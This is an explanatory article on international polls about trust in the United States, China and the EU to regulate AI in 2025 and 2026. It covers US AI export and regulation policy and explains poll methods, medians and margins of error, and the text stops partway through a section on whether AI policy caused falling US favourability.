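# Global public opinion polls on trusting the United States versus China on AI

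## The US policy in dispute and how to read the polls

Since 2025 several polling organisations have asked people around the world for their views of the United States and China as powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Some questions are about whether people trust either government, or the European Union, to regulate AI; others are about which country is ahead in AI or whose AI systems people would rely on. Much of the data comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation. Its Global Attitudes Survey is a yearly set of nationally representative surveys outside the US, which Pew runs alongside a panel of Americans.

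The poll results bear on a dispute about American policy. Since January 2025 the US government has openly sought to keep America dominant in AI by regulating lightly at home and exporting American AI. Critics say that pursuing dominance makes foreign publics view the United States less favourably and trust it less, and makes countries aligned with neither power more willing to turn to China. Others doubt that foreign publics are reacting to AI policy, or that public opinion determines which AI a country uses.

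### The claim and its opponents

Saif Khan, a former adviser on emerging technologies to the US secretary of commerce, made the critics' case in June 2026, shortly after the US government cut foreigners off from the newest models of the American company Anthropic. He expected much of the world to "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its maker cannot easily withdraw it. Christophe Grudler, a European lawmaker, concluded from the same episode that the US "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and would use it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

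Earlier critics objected to other US policies. In March 2025 the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* criticized a Biden-era rule that gave only 18 close allies unrestricted access to AI chips. It said the rule "alienates key allies" and encouraged other countries to hedge. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, complained instead of American absence, noting that US representatives at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 held few bilateral meetings and refused to sign the joint statement. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* went furthest, asserting that many countries were already turning from the US towards Beijing.

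A country that loses trust in American AI may not necessarily come to trust Chinese AI, though. In a commentary on the rivalry, the British think tank Chatham House (2025) described middle powers that face a binary choice between the US and China and start to consider owning the technology themselves. So a fall in trust in the US would support only half of the critics' claim, and the other half would need evidence about China.

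On the opposing side, Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for restricting Anthropic's models. Fishman told Reuters that American AI was a hard sell because the administration habitually used tariffs and sanctions against both allies and adversaries. Axios had argued much the same a year earlier in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which identified trade policy and the treatment of allies as the threat to America's position. Mistrust caused by the restrictions is hard to separate from mistrust caused by wider US policy, because the same person may cite both. Aura Salla, another European lawmaker, told Reuters that Europe could not build on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight, and also that repeated American threats against countries like Denmark had bred the mistrust.

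A different objection is that public opinion has little to do with adoption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected governments in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya to focus on concrete economic problems and largely ignore American complaints about their dealings with China unless Washington offered something tangible. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, noted that China can supply models, and often the infrastructure they run on, free or at much lower cost. Neither was writing about polls, but if they are right, a ministry or a hospital might choose between American and Chinese AI regardless of how the public feels about America.

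The administration rejects the critics' premise and argues that exports win friends. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has offered partners "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology", as quoted in Lawfare. All of these views are the judgements of officials, politicians and analysts, and most are about governments and firms. A poll can check whether the public in any country shares them.

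### The policy steps, by date

Foreign publics could have reacted to any of the following.

- January 23, 2025: President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- February 11, 2025: Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit against "excessive regulation" and, in remarks reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), promised that America would be the "partner of choice" for others. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement without the US, the Associated Press (2025) reported.
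- July 2025: The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with a section on exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. On July 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which offers federal loans, guarantees and other support for packages of chips, models and applications sold abroad, partly to "strengthen relationships with our allies".
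- December 2025: In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump tied US leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains".
- February 18, 2026: Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to oppose foreign "data sovereignty" laws, which limit how outside firms handle citizens' data, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A cable in April had them warn governments about alleged copying of US models by Chinese firms, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).
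- June 2026: On June 2 Trump asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily to 30 days of cybersecurity testing. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company suspended access worldwide. Washington lifted the controls on June 30, though it kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Late in the month 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals.
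- July 16, 2026: Rubio sent diplomats talking points against the "kill switch" story.
- August 14, 2026: Reuters revealed a draft letter telling those 35 signatories that they could not also join China's competing AI organisation. Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, could not establish when, or in what form, the letter would go out.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced AI chips that covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and aims to keep China from using computing power there. On November 19 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", in the wording of the Bloomberg report that ran as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

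The French agency AFP's version of the Shenzhen sentence, carried by Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has the word "globalist" instead. That would make the remark an attack on international rules but not national ones. At the same meeting, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

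The list groups at least three policies under one name: light regulation, the sale of American AI, and control over who may have it. These can conflict. In June 2026, European governments joined Pax Silica while Washington was limiting their access to the best models. A respondent abroad might welcome one of these policies and resent another, and may well have heard of none. The cables were confidential until Reuters obtained them, and executive orders rarely make the evening news in other countries. Ordinary people are more likely to notice a summit speech or a sudden loss of service.

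### How a cross-national poll is made

Pew designs its surveys centrally and hires local firms to carry them out, usually with at least 1,000 adults in each country. Participants are chosen at random so that the sample represents the population. For face-to-face surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design*, researchers randomly select large districts, then smaller areas within them, down to a city block or village. There, an interviewer may visit every fifth home and randomly choose one adult in the household. For telephone surveys, a computer dials random numbers.

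Pew's 2025 survey on AI used different methods in different countries. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, including Canada, Japan and most of the European ones, and sent interviewers to homes in ten others, including India, Kenya and Brazil. In Australia and the United States, it surveyed members of standing panels, who mostly answer online. Pew recruits its American panel from randomly drawn addresses. Abroad, it avoids opt-in online panels because it doubts that people who volunteer for surveys represent a whole population. People may answer an interviewer at the door differently from an online form, which is one reason to trust a comparison of Kenya in two successive years more than a comparison of Kenya with Australia.

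Some groups answer polls more readily than others, and pollsters weight the responses to correct for this. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a sample but 25% of the adult population. The pollster counts each graduate as 25/40, or 0.625 of a person, and everyone else as 75/60, or 1.25. Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. If people who distrust institutions also hang up on interviewers, the pollster can't detect that from census data.

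The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points. Real samples have larger margins because neighbours resemble one another and weighting adds noise. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. If the variance doubles, the margin grows to 4.4 points. A comparison between two such surveys includes the sampling error of both, so its margin is about 6.2 points. A five-point change in one country from one year to the next could therefore be chance, although similar changes in twenty countries would be hard to explain that way.

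The margin of error doesn't cover mistakes caused by awkward translation or by missing the views of people who never took part. Pew's March 2025 survey of Americans had a margin of only 1.9 points. 89% of the panel members Pew invited responded, but the rate falls to 3% once it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

The share of people who answer "not sure" also affects how to read a trust figure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reproduces Pew's question on regulating AI, which offers that answer along with four levels of trust. Two countries could each have 35% of people trusting the US, with 60% distrusting it and 5% unsure in the first, and 25% distrusting it and 40% unsure in the second. Most people in the first country would distrust the US, while many in the second would have no settled view. Trust can also rise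 from one year to the next because unsure people pick a side, and distrust may rise at the same time.

To summarize results from many countries, Pew reports the median, which is the middle value when the national percentages are ranked. If trust in five countries is 20, 25, 40, 60 and 75%, the median is 40%. It would still be 40% if trust in the bottom two fell to 5% and 10%. Adding two countries at 62% and 70% would raise it to 60%, even if nobody changed their mind. Each country counts equally, so India has the same weight as Greece. Medians from different years are comparable only if they cover the same countries, and Pew's list changes. It covered 25 countries in its 2025 survey on AI and 36 in its 2026 survey of views of the US, and neither survey included China.

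### Four questions that sound alike

A headline about "trust in China on AI" could rest on any of four quite different questions.

Pew's surveys measure trust to regulate AI as the share of people who have "a lot of" or "some" trust in a named government or body to regulate the use of AI effectively. The word "effectively" makes the US results harder to interpret, because someone who has heard Vance or Trump speak against regulation might answer "not too much" just to describe US policy, without disliking the country or even the policy.

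Favourability is the share of people with a favourable opinion of a country as a whole. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 42,151 people for their opinion of the US between February and May 2026. Favourability is the best single measure of goodwill, but wars, tariffs, presidents and films all affect it, which makes it hard to tell what caused that goodwill.

Perceived lead is a belief about which country is ahead in AI. Pew asked Americans about it in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*, and the British firm Public First asked about it in an international poll that Dahlkamp (2026) covers in *People around the world see a winner on AI*. Someone can think China is ahead and be alarmed by that. The belief can also be wrong, since few respondents can compare the two countries' best models.

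Trust in a country's AI systems is trust in the products, such as whether someone would rely on a chatbot built in California or Hangzhou, or give it their data. This kind of trust is the closest to the decision to adopt a system, but polls that measure it can miss the fear that Grudler and Salla voiced. A person may trust an American model's answers completely and still doubt that Washington will let them keep using it.

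### What would show that a policy changed opinion

A single survey cannot show that a US policy lowered trust in the country, because trust that is low the month after a speech may have been just as low the month before. Researchers would need at least to ask the same question, in the same words and countries and by the same method, before and after the policy. Even then, tariffs and threats to allies in the same months could also explain a change. Interview dates can rule out some explanations, since nobody interviewed in May 2026 was reacting to a ban imposed in June.

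Comparing countries helps more. The chip rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia and Indonesia but not the Philippines, and Pew surveyed all three that spring. If a later survey found that opinion of the US had fallen in Malaysia and Indonesia but held steady in the Philippines, the rule would be a plausible cause, provided nothing else had affected the countries differently in the meantime. The case would be stronger if trust in the US on AI fell more than general favourability, because anger over tariffs should lower both.

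An experiment is the most reliable way to measure how news of the June 2026 ban affects opinion of the US. A pollster shows a randomly chosen half of respondents a short news report on the ban and the other half an unrelated story, then asks everyone the same question about the US. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference beyond the margin of error comes from the report. The result would apply only to people who had just read about the ban, and in most countries nobody knows how many people ever did.

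## Pew's surveys on whom people trust to regulate AI, 2025 and 2026

Pew asked people outside the United States whom they trust to regulate AI in both 2025 and 2026, but the set of countries changed. The 2025 round is the better guide to opinion among America's allies, because it covered most of the large ones and Pew published the results for every country. The 2026 round produced the more striking headline, that people now trust China more than the United States to regulate AI.

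### What Pew asked in 2025

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January 8 and April 26, 2025. The American figures come from 3,605 members of Pew's US panel, who answered between March 24 and 30. Every respondent rated how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

The interviews began 12 days before Trump took office and ended about ten weeks after Vance's speech in Paris. Some people may therefore have answered while Joe Biden was still president. The AI Action Plan, the export programme and the restrictions on Anthropic's models all came later. The survey is therefore a baseline for measuring reactions to most of the disputed policies, though a less clear one for the earliest.

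Across the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust in the EU was similar, with 53% trusting it and 34% not. More people distrusted the US (48%) than trusted it (37%). China had the lowest trust, at 27%, with 60% distrusting it.

Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which could inflate the EU's result, but the median share who trusted the EU in the other 16 was still 48%, well above the US figure. Outside the US, the EU was more trusted than the US in 15 countries, and the two tied in Hungary. The US was more trusted in eight: India, South Korea, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

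### The US and China, country by country

Responses vary widely around the medians. The table below uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The first number in each pair is the percentage with some or a lot of trust, and the second is the percentage with little or none. The last column is trust in the US minus trust in China.

| Country | United States | China | European Union | US lead over China |
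|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 58 / 26 | 21 / 62 | 53 / 24 | +37 |
| India | 64 / 17 | 27 / 51 | 44 / 25 | +37 |
| Japan | 41 / 32 | 7 / 73 | 43 / 21 | +34 |
| Canada | 33 / 56 | 17 / 70 | 57 / 24 | +16 |
| Australia | 30 / 67 | 15 / 82 | 59 / 35 | +15 |
| United Kingdom | 37 / 48 | 24 / 62 | 56 / 28 | +13 |
| Germany | 33 / 56 | 23 / 65 | 71 / 21 | +10 |
| France | 21 / 71 | 17 / 74 | 47 / 46 | +4 |
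| Brazil | 35 / 45 | 32 / 46 | 26 / 48 | +3 |
| South Africa | 50 / 35 | 57 / 29 | 42 / 36 | −7 |
| Turkey | 23 / 66 | 32 / 52 | 36 / 49 | −9 |
| Indonesia | 54 / 33 | 64 / 24 | 58 / 27 | −10 |
| Mexico | 24 / 60 | 38 / 44 | 35 / 41 | −14 |

In 17 of the 24 countries surveyed outside the US, more people trusted the US than China to regulate AI. China led in six: Indonesia, Turkey, South Africa, Argentina, Mexico and, by one point, Italy. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each.

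Seven of those leads are four points or less, too small to mean much. They are the American leads in France, Greece, Spain, Brazil and Kenya, and the Chinese ones in Argentina and Italy. The same people rated both countries, so the margin of error differs from the one for comparing two separate surveys and depends on how many people trust only one of the countries. In Argentina, 35% trusted the US and 39% trusted China. Suppose 20% trusted both, so that 15% trusted only the US and 19% only China. For a simple random sample of 1,000, the 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.19 − 0.04²)/1,000), or 3.6 points. If clustering and weighting double the variance, the margin grows to 5.1 points, and China's four-point lead could easily be due to chance. Without those seven countries and Nigeria, the US leads in 12 countries and China in four.

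A US lead over China often does not mean that people trust the US. In France, 21% trusted the US and 17% trusted China, while more than 70% distrusted each. Two-thirds of Australians distrusted the US, but it still led China by 15 points because Australians distrusted China even more. More people distrusted than trusted the US in 15 of the 24 countries, and China in 19.

Answers also varied among America's allies. Most South Koreans trusted the US to regulate AI, as did 70% of Israelis. In Japan, only 41% did, but 27% were unsure, so trust still exceeded distrust. Views of the US were clearly negative in Canada and most of western Europe, where people put much more trust in the EU or their own government. Among Germans, for example, 71% trusted the EU and 70% trusted Germany. This pattern fits Chatham House's description of middle powers thinking about owning the technology themselves better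 than it fits a turn to China.

China's clear leads in four countries also have different causes. In Indonesia and South Africa, at least half of adults trusted the US and somewhat more trusted China, so someone there could be comfortable with either country's role in AI. In Mexico and Turkey, fewer than a quarter trusted the US, and China led with only 38% in Mexico and 32% in Turkey. Only these last two results look like a rejection of the US.

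Some respondents knew very little about AI. Pew first described AI in one sentence, then asked how much people had heard or read about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing at all and 4% gave no answer, leaving 48% (after rounding) who had heard at least a little. Yet 62% of Kenyans trusted the US to regulate AI, so at least 14% trusted it to do so without reporting that they had heard of AI. The same subtraction gives at least 18% in India. These people were probably giving their general impression of the United States, since they can hardly have been judging its AI policy.

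### Who trusts whom within a country

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, breaks down the answers by politics and age. In 15 countries, including the US, people on the political right trusted the US more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia, where 53% of people on the right and 15% of those on the left trusted the US. In Canada it was 47% compared with 21%, and in Spain 45% compared with 21%. Turkey was the exception, with more trust on the left (30%) than on the right (16%). Pew did not ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya.

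Left-wing and right-wing Australians were judging the same American policy, so the 38-point gap between them suggests that many were reacting to something broader. The newly elected Republican president is an obvious candidate. Light regulation itself may also appeal more to the right. The survey had no earlier round, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap was as wide under Biden.

Support for right-wing populist parties had a similar effect in Europe. Supporters of Alternative for Germany, France's National Rally, Reform UK, Spain's Vox and several similar parties were more likely than others in their countries to trust the US to regulate AI, and less likely to trust the EU. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. In Sweden, the gap between supporters and opponents of the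 Sweden Democrats was 21 points.

In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. The figures were 54% and 21% in Spain, 44% and 22% in Turkey, and 33% and 16% in the UK. Among all Spanish adults, trust in China and trust in the US were nearly equal. Part of the age gap arises because older people in several countries were more likely to answer "not sure". Younger adults were more likely than older adults to trust the US in only ten countries, including Nigeria, where the figures were 82% and 65%.

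Trust also varied with people's feelings about AI. In Brazil, 58% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the US to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were more concerned. In Mexico, 56% of the more excited group trusted China, compared with 32% of the more concerned group. Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern for the EU and for people's own countries. If the public becomes more worried about AI, trust in every regulator could fall without any change in government policy. People's overall opinion of a country also strongly influences whether they trust it to regulate AI.

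### Americans and their own government

Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans and Republican-leaning independents (54%) than among Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents (36%). Americans trusted the EU about as much as the US (43%), but only 13% trusted China.

The polling company Ipsos found a lower American figure, 31%. It appears in the 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The index's public opinion chapter (Stanford HAI, 2026) combines several large surveys, including those of Ipsos and Pew. According to a summary by ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was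 81%.

Ipsos asked whether people trust their own *government* to regulate AI *responsibly*, while Pew asked whether they trust the United States to regulate it *effectively*. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration might still have some faith in the United States, which also has a Congress, courts and 50 state governments. Someone might also think a government's rules are irresponsible but expect it to enforce them effectively. The surveys' samples and dates also differ, so wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap.

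The two surveys found similar levels of trust in Indonesia, where 76% trusted the government in the Ipsos survey and 74% trusted the country in Pew's. The difference in wording may matter more where many people dislike whoever is in power. ISCA blurs the distinction by also describing Pew's results as trust to regulate AI "responsibly".

Whether the true American figure is nearer 31% or 44%, some Americans, like some people abroad, distrust Washington as an AI regulator. ISCA also reports that 41% of Americans thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. People abroad who distrust the US on AI may also think its regulation will not go far enough.

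### The 2026 follow-up

On September 17, 2026, Pew published *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, by Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 places for the report between February and June 2026. The report is mainly about jobs and inequality, with one chapter on trust in China, the US and the EU.

*Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) is the fullest press account of that chapter. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the US and 34% trusted the EU. The newspaper named five places where more people trusted China than either the US or the EU, none of which Pew had surveyed in 2025: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

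The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN made the result sound much broader. The headline of its article *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) omits the countries and income groups the result covers, though the summary beneath it limits the finding to "12 countries and regions", fewer than a third of the places in Pew's survey. If The News International's list of five is complete, China did not lead both the US and the EU in the other seven. Even the favourable median for trust in China was only 43%.

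Pew's 2025 question asked respondents to rate each power separately, so a person could trust all of them or none. An eight-point lead for China in the medians therefore does not mean that more people would pick China if they had to choose.

The press figures don't show how high-income countries answered in 2026. If CGTN's twelve places and The News International's seven middle-income countries are both right, the other five should be high-income. The 2025 results give some reason to doubt that China led in those five. Across that year's 15 high-income countries outside the US, the medians work out at 54% for the EU, 35% for the US and 22% for China.

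### Why the two years do not make a trend

The 2025 survey included nine middle-income countries: India, Indonesia, Turkey, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Their median levels of trust were 50% for the US, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. In 2026, the seven-country medians were 35%, 34% and 43%, respectively. The apparent 15-point drop for the US, and China's apparent lead over it, may partly reflect the different groups of countries.

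The 2025 answers alone can produce nearly the same reversal. Here are the nine countries' levels of trust in the US, in order:

23, 24, 35, 35, **50**, 54, 62, 64, 79

The middle value is South Africa's 50%. Now take out Kenya (62%) and India (64%), leaving seven countries:

23, 24, 35, **35**, 50, 54, 79

When the 2025 results are limited to the same seven countries, the median share of people who trust the United States to regulate AI drops to 35%, matching the 2026 figure. The median for China stays at 39%, and the EU's falls to 36%. This puts China first, but the change comes from the choice of countries, since all the answers date from early 2025.

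The list of countries changed by much more than the removal of two. At least some of the seven middle-income countries in 2026 were new, and these included places where China was well ahead of its rivals or where people may have had their own reasons to distrust Washington. Trust in the US may still have fallen in Kenya or Brazil, but comparing these medians cannot show whether it did.

Comparing the two years requires countries where Pew asked the trust question in both. Pew Research Center (2026) listed 37 places in its report on views of China, made up of all 25 countries from the 2025 AI survey and 12 newcomers. According to CGTN, Pew asked the trust question in 12 places. Seven of these are the middle-income countries covered by The News International's median, and the other five are high-income. Only two newcomers, Chile and Singapore, are high-income. If both press accounts are accurate,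 at least three of the five high-income countries must therefore have answered the question in 2025 as well.

A change in trust in those countries could be real if it were large enough. NPR (2026) reported margins of error between 2.3 and 5.5 points for individual countries in Pew's survey that spring. If a country had the same margin in both years, its trust in the US would have to change by more than about 3 points with the smallest margin, or nearly 8 with the largest, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a large fall would be hard to attribute to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, because Pew finished interviewing for its report on China in all 37 places by May 13.

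## General views of the US and China, and whether they explain trust on AI

Pew first asked about trust to regulate AI in 2025, but it has measured foreign opinion of the United States for more than two decades. Answers to the general questions show how far that opinion has fallen, and they help test whether people who distrust the US on AI are reacting to its AI policy or simply dislike the country.

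### How opinion changed from 2023 to 2026

In *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) tracked the same 20 countries through four yearly surveys, so changes in the list of countries do not affect the medians below. "Confidence" means confidence that a leader will do the right thing regarding world affairs.

| Median across 20 countries (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
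|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the US | 58 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Favourable view of China | 32 | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Confidence in the US president (Biden, then Trump from 2025) | 54 | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

The US led China by ten points in favourability in spring 2025, but a year later China led by ten points. The share of Canadians with a favourable view of the US had already fallen from 54% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to SaskNow's *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as ‘reliable’ as global confidence in Washington sags* (2026). That left the two countries level among Canadians. Indonesians and South Africans already viewed China more favourably than the US in spring 2025.

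In the 2026 round, China's rating was higher than America's in 27 of the 36 countries, though its lead in Colombia was only three points, which Pew treats as about even. The US was clearly ahead in six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. A median of 34% across the 36 countries had confidence in Xi, and 23% in Trump.

*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compared favourability of the US in 2026 with the previous year in 24 countries. Favourability fell significantly in 15 of them, with double-digit drops in Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. It rose only in Mexico, from 29% to 40%.

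In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations interprets these results as American decline more than a Chinese surge. The medians partly support this view, as the US has lost 22 points since 2023 while China has gained 14. But China's gain is substantial, and in Canada it exceeded the American loss, with favourability of China rising by 30 points and that of the US falling by 24. In Latin America, views of China mostly held steady over the past year while views of the US worsened. Critics' warnings that countries are turning to China are therefore better supported by the evidence from Canada than by that from Brazil.

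Pew also asked whether the US is a reliable partner. The share of Canadians who said it was fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. Over the same period, the share fell from 83% to 31% in Sweden, from 83% to 39% in Germany and from 76% to 59% in Japan. Of the 17 countries where Pew asked in both years, the share rose only in Hungary and Israel.

European politicians worry that Washington might cut off access to American AI, which is close to a concern about reliability. However, Pew's question doesn't mention technology, and the four-year gap between rounds makes it impossible to say how much of the fall happened under Biden.

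### Two other international surveys

*Seeking Security and Opportunity in a Stormy World* (2026), a Rockefeller Foundation poll, covered more than 35,000 people in 34 countries between July 21 and August 5. It found that 39% were comfortable with the US taking a leading role in the world and 37% with China doing so, compared with 60% for Canada and 55% for the EU (Ruberry, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, Semafor, September 2026).

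These figures are low, but there is no earlier figure to show whether trust fell, because the foundation did not ask the question in 2025, according to *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* (Shalal, 2026). The poll shows that many people want neither power in charge, with 61% supporting countries working together without the US or China. Comfort with China was much higher in developing countries (53%) than in wealthier ones (23%).

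Gallup, another American polling company, found that median approval of US leadership across more than 130 countries fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while approval of China's leadership stood at 36%, according to Semafor's *World views China better than US, poll finds* (2026). China therefore had the higher rating in Gallup's data a year before it overtook the US in Pew's 20-country medians. The two pollsters cover different countries, and Gallup asks about a country's leadership, which people may judge more harshly than the country itself.

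### Does trust on AI follow general opinion?

In every country outside the US that Pew surveyed in 2025, people with a favourable view of the US were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The difference was large in Turkey, where 57% of those with a favourable view trusted the US on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable one. Pew found the same pattern for China. In Turkey, 55% of people who viewed China favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 21% of those who did not.

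The Turkish figures show how much a change in general opinion could affect trust on AI. Overall, 23% of Turks trusted the US to regulate AI in 2025. Leaving aside people who gave no opinion of the US, let *f* be the share who viewed it favourably:

57*f* + 12(1 − *f*) = 23, so *f* ≈ 0.24

By 2026, only 13% of Turks viewed the US favourably. If 57% of that group and 12% of other Turks still trusted the US on AI, overall trust would be 0.13 × 57 + 0.87 × 12, or about 18%. That would be a five-point fall without anyone changing their mind about American AI policy.

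The table makes the same comparison across countries, showing the US lead over China in favourability beside its lead in trust to regulate AI. Subtracting one rating from the other removes some of the effect of national habits, such as Nigerians tending to rate both powers highly. The favourability figures date from a year after the AI figures, so the comparison is less reliable where opinion changed quickly.

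| Country | Favourable to US / China, 2026 (%) | US lead in favourability | US lead in trust on AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 81 / 19 | +62 | +48 |
| Japan | 50 / 11 | +39 | +34 |
| India | 45 / 23 | +22 | +37 |
| South Korea | 45 / 28 | +17 | +37 |
| Brazil | 47 / 46 | +1 | +3 |
| Canada | 33 / 44 | −11 | +16 |
| Mexico | 40 / 59 | −19 | −14 |
| Indonesia | 29 / 72 | −43 | −10 |

Countries where the US has a larger lead over China in favorability also tend to give it a larger lead in trust on AI. Across the 24 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two leads is 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Without Israel, the most extreme case, it is still 0.87. Most of the variation between countries in whom people trust on AI therefore matches variation in which power they like.

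Some of the mismatches arise because the two surveys were taken at different times. In South Korea, favourability of the US fell by at least ten points between them, so the US lead over China in favourability in 2025 was probably much closer to its lead on AI. Favourability of the US also fell by at least ten points in Indonesia, which would explain part of the mismatch there.

Canada is harder to explain. Canadians viewed the US and China equally favourably in 2025, yet the US was well ahead of China in trust on AI. India is also an exception, since 64% trusted the US on AI, far more than the 45% who viewed it favourably in 2026. Pew did not list India among the countries with double-digit falls. In Mexico, the US was even less popular in 2025 than the table suggests, so it probably trailed China by more in favourability than in trust on AI.

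In all three countries, the US did better against China on AI than its general popularity would predict. In Brazil, it may have done worse. The US lead over China there looks almost the same on general popularity as on AI, but Brazilians' opinion of the US worsened between the surveys, so in 2025 the US was probably several points more popular than China without being much more trusted on AI.

People can like one country more and still trust the other more on a particular matter. In the 2026 survey, a median of 39% said the US government respects its people's personal freedoms, while 26% said so of China's. Among Canadians the figures were 34% and 13%, even though more of them viewed China favourably than the US. Australians also had a better opinion of China than of the US in Pew's survey, by 31% to 24%. But in the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*, a separate poll, 28% of Australians trusted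 China to act responsibly in the world and 31% trusted the US. Concern about freedoms might therefore help the US on AI, although it did little to help in Italy, where the two countries were almost tied on AI.

The 2025 data also give little sign that people distrust the US on AI more than their general view of it would suggest. In the 20 countries with yearly data, the median share who viewed the US favourably was 48%, and the median share who trusted it to regulate AI works out at 35%. For China, the figures were 38% and 28%. Trust on AI was about three-quarters of favourability for both. If Washington's approach to AI had damaged trust in the US beyond the effect of its general unpopularity, the US ratio should be lower than China's, unless China had a similar problem.

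### What the correlation can and cannot show

The difference between 57% and 12% in Turkey shows that a person's opinion of the US is a good predictor of whether they trust it on AI, but not which opinion came first. Someone who dislikes Trump may assume that his government will regulate AI badly. Someone else may hear that American companies are releasing dangerous systems with little oversight and come to think less of the United States. The survey would record both people as distrusting the US on AI and viewing it unfavourably.

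A third factor, such as right-wing views, could make people both more positive about the US in general and more inclined to trust it on AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people of the same age, education and ideology, but they cannot measure everything that makes one person more pro-American than another.

Most respondents probably start from their general opinion of the United States, since almost everyone has some impression of the country and far fewer have followed its AI policy. This is especially likely for the Indians and Kenyans who trusted the US on AI without having heard of AI.

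Still, technology has affected foreign opinion of the US before. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how widely the US could intercept communications. In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who believed the US government respected personal freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014 and 43% in 2015. The share of Brazilians who believed this fell from 76% to 51% in the first year, while the share of Japanese people hardly changed at first, from 85% to 84%. The disclosures were front-page news for months, and Pew happened to have asked about freedoms before they appeared.

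### Could AI policy have caused the fall?

There is no such baseline for AI from before 2025. The yearly favourability figures are the nearest substitute, and their dates rule out some of the disputed policies as causes.

Median favourability of the US in the 20 countries fell by 22 points between 2023 and 2026. It fell by four points by spring 2024, before Trump returned to office, and by another six by spring 2025, when the current AI policy had barely begun. In Canada, it fell by 20 points between spring 2024 and spring 2025, then by one point over the following year, as the US government published the AI Action Plan and launched its export programme.

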